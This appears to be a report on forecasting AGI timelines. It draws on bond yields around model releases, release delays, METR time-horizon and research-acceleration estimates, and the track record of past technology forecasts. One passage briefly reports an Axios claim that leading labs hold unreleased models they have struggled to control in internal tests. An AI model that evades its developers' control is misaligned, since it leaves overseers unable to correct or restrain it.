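Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for a forecast of AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now, so they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings. If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also prefer to spend now, because their savings would then be useless, and this also raises rates.

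A simple version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now for its own sake, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the annual probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, it is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 3% annual risk of extinction, it is 6%.

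The rate on a long-term bond reflects many years and many possible futures. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and then raises growth to 10%. The 30-year rate is the average of ten years at 3% and 20 years at 11%, or 8.3%. If AGI has only a 30% chance of arriving, the rate is 3.9%. This is because a bond that pays a dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if there is no AGI and 8 cents if there is, for a weighted average of 31 cents. If the 30% is instead the chance that everyone dies before the bond pays, the rate is 4.2%.

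A 30% chance of AGI would therefore raise the 30-year rate by about one percentage point in this example. Government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a change of that size.

Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. In later work, they found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates, as the theory predicts.

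Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. A tenth television is worth little to anyone, but people might want to save a great deal to buy an AI-invented drug that added 30 years of healthy life.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether investors react to AI news. It measures how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To check whether the changes were due to chance, it compares these dates with randomly chosen dates from the same years.

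Yields fell, although the simple theory predicts that good news about AI will raise them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It began before the models were released, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of them. Yields also fell on bonds that protect against inflation, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

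Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to classify each release as good or bad news about AI progress. A release counted as good news if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around it. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases, and the fall around the others was not statistically significant. The result did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

Taken at face value, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Such outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set γ at 2 in the formula above. If the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to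 believe and a reason to look for other explanations.

One way AGI could lower interest rates is by increasing inequality. If AI mostly enriches people who own shares, other savers may expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Wealthy people also save more of their income, which could further increase demand for bonds.

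Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer by raising future tax revenue. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would increase the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, enough to lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. The investment firm PIMCO cites public finances as one reason AI may lower rates, and adds that greater uncertainty about the future may lead people to save more. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty about consumption explained their result.

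*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Both results would be hard to explain by faster AI progress alone.

### Inattentive investors

Long-term rates are a weak indicator of AGI if most bond investors never think about it. The reaction to model releases suggests that some investors pay attention to AI, but they could be responding to its effects on profits or taxes over the next few years, without any view on AGI.

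Someone who believes that AGI will raise interest rates, and that other investors are overlooking this, can bet against long-term bonds. If the yield on a 30-year bond with no interest payments rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%. The bet can pay off before AGI arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds, so it partly avoids the problem of what money will be worth afterwards. But the trader has to pay to keep the bet open, and other investors may take years to notice.

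The trader also has to predict whether interest rates will rise or fall. Maresca (2025) argued that people would compete to build up wealth before AGI, because their wealth would determine their share of the gains, and that this could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In his 2026 model, however, AGI lowers rates, so a trader who correctly foresaw AGI but bet on higher rates could still lose money.

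## Release dates, delays and research speed as indicators

Outsiders can't watch an AI company's research, but they can see when it releases a model. Bets on release dates pay out within weeks, and employees who trade on inside knowledge can make the prices fairly accurate. Suppose the price of a contract on a new model's release by the end of March falls from 80 to 30 cents. Traders evidently expect a delay, but the price doesn't show why. Some causes would mean AGI is further away than forecasters thought, and others would mean it is closer.

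### Five reasons for a delay

The table gives invented numbers for a forecaster who starts with a 30% probability of AGI by some date and learns that a company has put off a major release by three months.

| Cause | Probability of this cause | AGI by the date | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed training run | 30% | 20% | The company trains the model again, or releases one that is little better than the last |
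| Chip shortage | 20% | 25% | The company limits customers' use of existing models, and competitors are late too |
| Safety hold | 20% | 35% | Outside evaluators describe an unreleased model with dangerous abilities |
| Government review | 10% | 30% | Other companies' releases slip by about the same number of days |
| Strong model kept for internal use | 20% | 45% | Scores of internal models rise while public releases stall |

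The weighted average of the AGI probabilities is 30%, so the delay alone should not change the forecast. Learning the cause could lower it to 20% or raise it to 45%. By the entropy formula, knowing the cause would resolve about 3% of the uncertainty on average. A market on AGI "if the release is late" would have the same confounding problem as before, because it would mix all five causes.

A chip shortage matters much more if it lasts. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to that of training compute. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that now doubles every four months would take eight months to double, and a level six doublings away would arrive in four years instead of two. In their model, better software alone cannot keep accelerating AI progress, so its dates may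 be too late if AI takes over much of the research.

### Government reviews and withheld models

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An indicator based on Anthropic's best public model would have shown lower capability for those 19 days, even though the company knew as much about building AI as before. The withdrawal was at most weak evidence that officials thought the models were dangerous.

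Models that companies never release are harder to account for. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do so, public releases could stall while AI keeps improving.

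A longer wait between finishing a model and releasing it can look like slower progress. If a company used to release models two months after finishing them and now takes five, its releases pause for three months and then continue at the old pace, even if its research has not slowed.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's internal models show progress speeding up. Looking only at public models, one could argue instead that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at its old rate.

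### A six-week delay that costs three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his paragraph about it. Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and not in response to any incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

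When the AI Futures Project ran the delay through its forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland (2026) reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks it is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. They can run experiments, improve their training methods and get help from existing models. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November, so the finished model should be better than one started in November. They mainly lose six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would make research 6% faster than the old one does (an invented figure), they would lose about 2.5 days of progress over the 42 days without it.

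The delay could therefore push back the model's release by six weeks and AGI by a few days. If another company were going to reach AGI first, the delay might not push back AGI at all.

A waiting period before researchers may use a new model causes a longer delay, because it applies to every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over its research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider, Lifland's predicted delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

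Anthropic's decision to hold up training to improve security also suggests that the company probably expects its next model to be powerful. In September, Amodei (2026) had already called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing how fast AI had advanced since the summer. For someone who had not yet allowed for that expectation, the announcement might be a reason to move the AGI forecast earlier by more than three days.

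### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. People first do a large set of tasks, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

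where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is ten hours and β is 1, the model completes half of the ten-hour tasks and 80% of the 2.5-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. The model itself might finish them in minutes.

The recent trend is faster than the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A change in training methods may partly explain the faster progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

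The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months.

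METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

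### Which horizon would mean AGI?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses Epoch Capabilities Index scores to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. Extrapolating from that figure, with a doubling every four months and 2,000 working hours in a year, gives these dates.

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
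| One month | 2.6 | July 2027 |
| One year | 6.2 | September 2028 |
| Three years | 7.8 | April 2029 |

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

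Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings of the time horizon will speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach one year in April 2028 and become infinite after 40 months. A small change in the assumed trend therefore matters more than ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

Naam thinks the extrapolation is misleading because AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. He estimates 80% horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using data the companies published about their own staff's use of AI. Some of the gap exists because the 26.7 hours refer to a better model. When he compares the same models, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October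 than the benchmark trend predicts.

Critics answered that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks in the data may have been impossible. People also fail at some of the work their managers give them, so an AI might match them on real work with a shorter horizon than it would need on a benchmark. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason not to take a one-year horizon on METR's tasks as proof that AI can do a year's work in an ordinary job.

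### Extrapolating the research speed-up

How much AI speeds up AI research bears on AGI more directly than task length does. But research depends on computing power for experiments, not only on coding. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research overall to go twice as fast.

In August the AI Futures Project began extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ now, doubles its excess over 1 every d months and has to reach U, the wait is

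t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
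| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |

His overall median of November 2027 also drew on the project's full model, which simulates how automation speeds up further progress.

The required uplift hardly affects the date, but the present uplift affects it a lot and is hard to measure. The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April. A METR experiment gave an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In a May review of another Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Surveys can still show a trend if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. Between two surveys seven months apart, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4.

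### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then looked for the speed-up in the models themselves, spending 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. Its staff reviewed test scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR concluded that Anthropic improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose in each period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.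 METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

Whether research runs at 1.3 times or three times its old pace makes a large difference to an AGI forecast. If AGI needs four more years of progress at the old pace, it would take about three years at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace and 16 months at three times, even without further acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

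Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public statements had given a weaker signal. In August the company wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A forecaster can miss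 most of a trend when a company reports only whether it has crossed a threshold.

A market on research speed would need a rule that outsiders can apply. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a threefold acceleration in terms of the growth of effective compute, but some participants still seemed to understand it differently.

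### How the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts

Besides the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's programmers, the project tracks two harder milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace all the company's human researchers, including the best. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it meets or exceeds most definitions of AGI. All the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

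| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The November change is larger than it looks in the table, because the last row is for a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

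METR's findings were the main reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Taking METR's ratio of 1.9 and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives the same figure. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They updated the model on this surprise by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule to simulations, but the result relies on the few futures that fit, which come from the extremes of distributions the forecasters had mostly guessed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later.

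Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Another extends Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI has automated. The results agree fairly well, but most rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect several of them.

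### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Under one model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

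Tadepalli also doubts researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. On Tadepalli's assumptions, even a speedup of 7 times would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than an older model, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. This implies a speedup of only 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 1.11 times as fast.

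Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives 1.38, which would account for nearly all of the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, but not for the 1.9 at Anthropic. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI survey implies. Tadepalli also notes that Google's latest public models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which would be surprising if stronger internal models gave those two companies a decisive advantage.

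Others accept more of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The findings count against the view that extra research labor is almost useless without faster growth in compute, but they don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace.

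For AGI, the most important disagreement is over what happens after AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures model treats the step from there to superiority in nearly all intellectual work as more of the same research. Tadepalli replies that this step may require data from other fields that is slow to collect, and that METR's findings have no bearing on this. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance in 2027 and thinks Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow before 2028 in only a quarter of those cases. The forecaster would then give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 15% chance, less than half of the project's lowest figure.

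## How well such forecasts have done in the past

Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue, training compute or time horizons assume that a trend will continue and that AGI lies along it. Nobody can score their dates for AGI yet, but researchers have tested the first assumption on dozens of older technologies, and enough forecasting questions about AI have resolved to show some of the mistakes forecasters make.

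### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage each year:

C = C₀ e^(−mt)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied airplane manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on how many units people have made so far:

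C = C₁ x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while its cumulative production doubles every two years. Moore's law (a 10% fall each year) and Wright's law (a 19% fall with each doubling) both fit this record. If doubling then starts to take four years, a product that costs $100 now would cost $35 after ten years under Moore's law and $59 under Wright's law. Forecasters face a similar choice with AI when they ask whether a chip shortage would slow progress.

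In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

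Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. If both laws give the same date, the second forecast therefore adds little evidence.

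Errors grow with the forecasting horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so even a cost above their 2020 forecast would have been within the expected error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth and checked it against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. In simplified form, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

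K √(h + h²/n)

where K is the size of the random yearly changes, h is the horizon in years, and n is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The h is there because random changes accumulate. The h²/n is there because a short history gives a poor estimate of the trend, and that mistake grows every year.

The table shows the formula's results for three of their technologies, when forecasting ten years ahead from 20 years of data. The last column shows how long the trend takes to change by the amount of the error.

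| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | Factor of 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Solar modules | 10% | Factor of 1.8 | 5.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | Factor of 25 | 3.8 |

Real errors were about 40% larger than this, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. Still, when a cost is falling fast, the forecast date can be useful even if the forecast cost is very uncertain. For DNA sequencing, the cost forecast could be wrong by a factor of 25 and the date would still be only about four years early or late.

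These results probably make trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. For decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Someone forecasting in 1960 could not have known which technologies to leave out. AI forecasters face the same problem. People chart time horizons and revenue because those have grown quickly. In the study's forecasts of more than 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

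### Moravec's threshold

Forecasting an event from a cost curve also requires knowing which point on the curve corresponds to the event. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec spent three decades trying to find that point for human-level AI.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec concluded that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

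That was not the first estimate. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists the earlier ones.

| Made in | Operations per second needed | When the hardware would be available |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
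| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The computing threshold rose a hundredfold, which alone delays the date by ten years if computers double in power every 18 months. Most of the remaining delay came from Moravec's changing view of how much people would spend. No AI project on the scale of the Apollo program appeared, so the hardware had to become cheap enough for ordinary researchers.

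Moravec forecast hardware prices fairly well. Grace (2015) found that they were close to the latest extrapolation in his graph. The V100, a chip from 2017, does 125 trillion operations a second, although it cost far more than $1,000 and its operations are simpler than the ones Moravec counted. Hardware with roughly the power he thought human-level AI needed therefore arrived within the range of his forecasts, but the AI did not. One reason is that training an AI takes far more computation than a human brain performs during childhood.

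Chess is a more encouraging case. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote a textbook in which they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs and people are rated on the same scale, so nobody had to guess what rating a program would need. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think most other AI forecasts did poorly because their targets, such as "machine intelligence", had no such scale.

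By this standard, a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon resembles the chess forecast. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is closer to Moravec's if it assumes that a particular time horizon, revenue or amount of compute will be enough.

### Grading old predictions

Reviews of long-range technology forecasts report very different success rates, mainly because they define success differently. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, using sources that included a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communications and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

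The grading was lenient. A technology counted if any country had successfully tested a complete system, even if no army used it. A prediction that came true 15 years early counted as much as one that came true on time. Where a forecaster had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti removed the condition. Their list also covered opposite outcomes, since one prediction was that aircraft would shoot each other down with lasers and another was that there would be no laser weapons on aircraft or on the ground.

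Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a stricter test to 435 predictions made at least ten years ahead. A prediction of a single date passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the predictions passed, as did 37% of those about technology. The latest Metaculus median date for general AI is April 2030, which would have to be right to within about a year to pass this test.

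Ten-year forecasts and forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded at about the same rate. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year one, so the similar rates don't mean that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

Forecasts extrapolated from data succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found, more usefully, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

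Forecasts about computing have done relatively well. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half of the predictions were good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications were. Albright attributes this to steady trends in those fields that were already visible in 1967. AI has such trends too, although AGI might also depend on robots, which belong partly to the less predictable group of physical technologies.

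None of these reviews measures how often forecasters failed to predict a technology that did arrive. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as wrong predictions. A review that grades only the predictions people made would not count a failure to foresee ChatGPT, for example.

### Forecasts too vague to grade

Forecasts are hard to grade even years after their deadlines. The 1964 RAND report predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and machines with a high IQ by 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* raises the questions of how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable, and whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. The report also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins assumed that researchers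 had probably misunderstood the prediction.

About 41% of the predictions that Mullins graded needed moderate or heavy interpretation, and researchers could verify only 57% of those that were specific enough to assess. Luu reviewed the predictions of famous futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy, but could not score John Naisbitt because his predictions were too vague.

Old forecasts also rarely included probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the Mullins study, concluded that we can learn little from past long-range forecasts about how far to trust new ones. The detailed criteria and explicit probabilities on Metaculus avoid many of these problems, even when the criteria describe AGI badly.

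### Warning lists and indexes

Intelligence agencies have long used indicators for events too rare to forecast from a track record. Analysts write down in advance what a country would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel, calling up reservists and canceling leave, and then watch for those steps. The list keeps them from explaining away each sign as it appears.

A country may take many of the same steps for a military exercise as for an invasion. Suppose troops gather before 90% of invasions and in 10% of years without one. The likelihood ratio is 9, but seeing troops gather would raise an initial 2% chance of invasion to only about 16%.

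People who collect the evidence can also distort it. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, including the number of lit windows in government buildings at night. Officers reported such signs because they had been told to, often without believing that an attack was coming, and their superiors could take the reports as confirmation. An AI company that rewards staff for finding signs of research acceleration could make the same mistake.

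The think tank CSET tried to connect short-term questions to long-term trends on Foretell, a forecasting platform it launched in 2020. Its researchers broke a broad subject into measurable quantities, asked a crowd to forecast each one, compared the forecasts with projections from past data, and combined the differences into an index.

An index for AGI could combine crowd forecasts of revenue, chip sales and the time horizon. If the forecasts were 1.0 standard deviation above trend for revenue, 0.5 above for chip sales and 0.3 below for the time horizon, an equally weighted index would be +0.4. That would suggest somewhat faster progress than past trends imply, but it wouldn't give a date for AGI. People can score each forecast when it resolves, but no event will show whether the weights were right.

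### Resolved questions about AI

Metaculus analyzed 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The crowd's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. That is as good as giving the correct answer a probability of 54.5% every time. A second forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, scored 0.182, equivalent to 57%.

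Users did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "before 2027" and "before 2028". The crowd got 0.096, and a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range got 0.172. But anyone who knows roughly where a trend stands can beat an even spread. Metaculus staff also said the crowd had been overconfident on the worst-scoring questions.

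A sample of 64 questions is also small. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Some of the questions were about AI laws, company strategy and export bans, so the score only partly measures how well the crowd forecast AI's capabilities.

A single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. For example, before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that a program would beat a professional at the board game Go, and afterwards they gave 90%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

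State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the forecasts that this yearly review makes for the following 12 months. Of 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024, 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 did not. Only two of the next year's ten came true, and five partly did. *Predictions* says the events are deliberately chosen to be unlikely, so a 53% success rate could be impressive, but readers can't tell because the forecasts don't include probabilities.

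The clearest failure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts forecast, among other things, how AI would perform on three benchmarks by mid-2025 and whether it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Among the benchmarks, MATH consists of competition problems and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI doing at least as well as it did.

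| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
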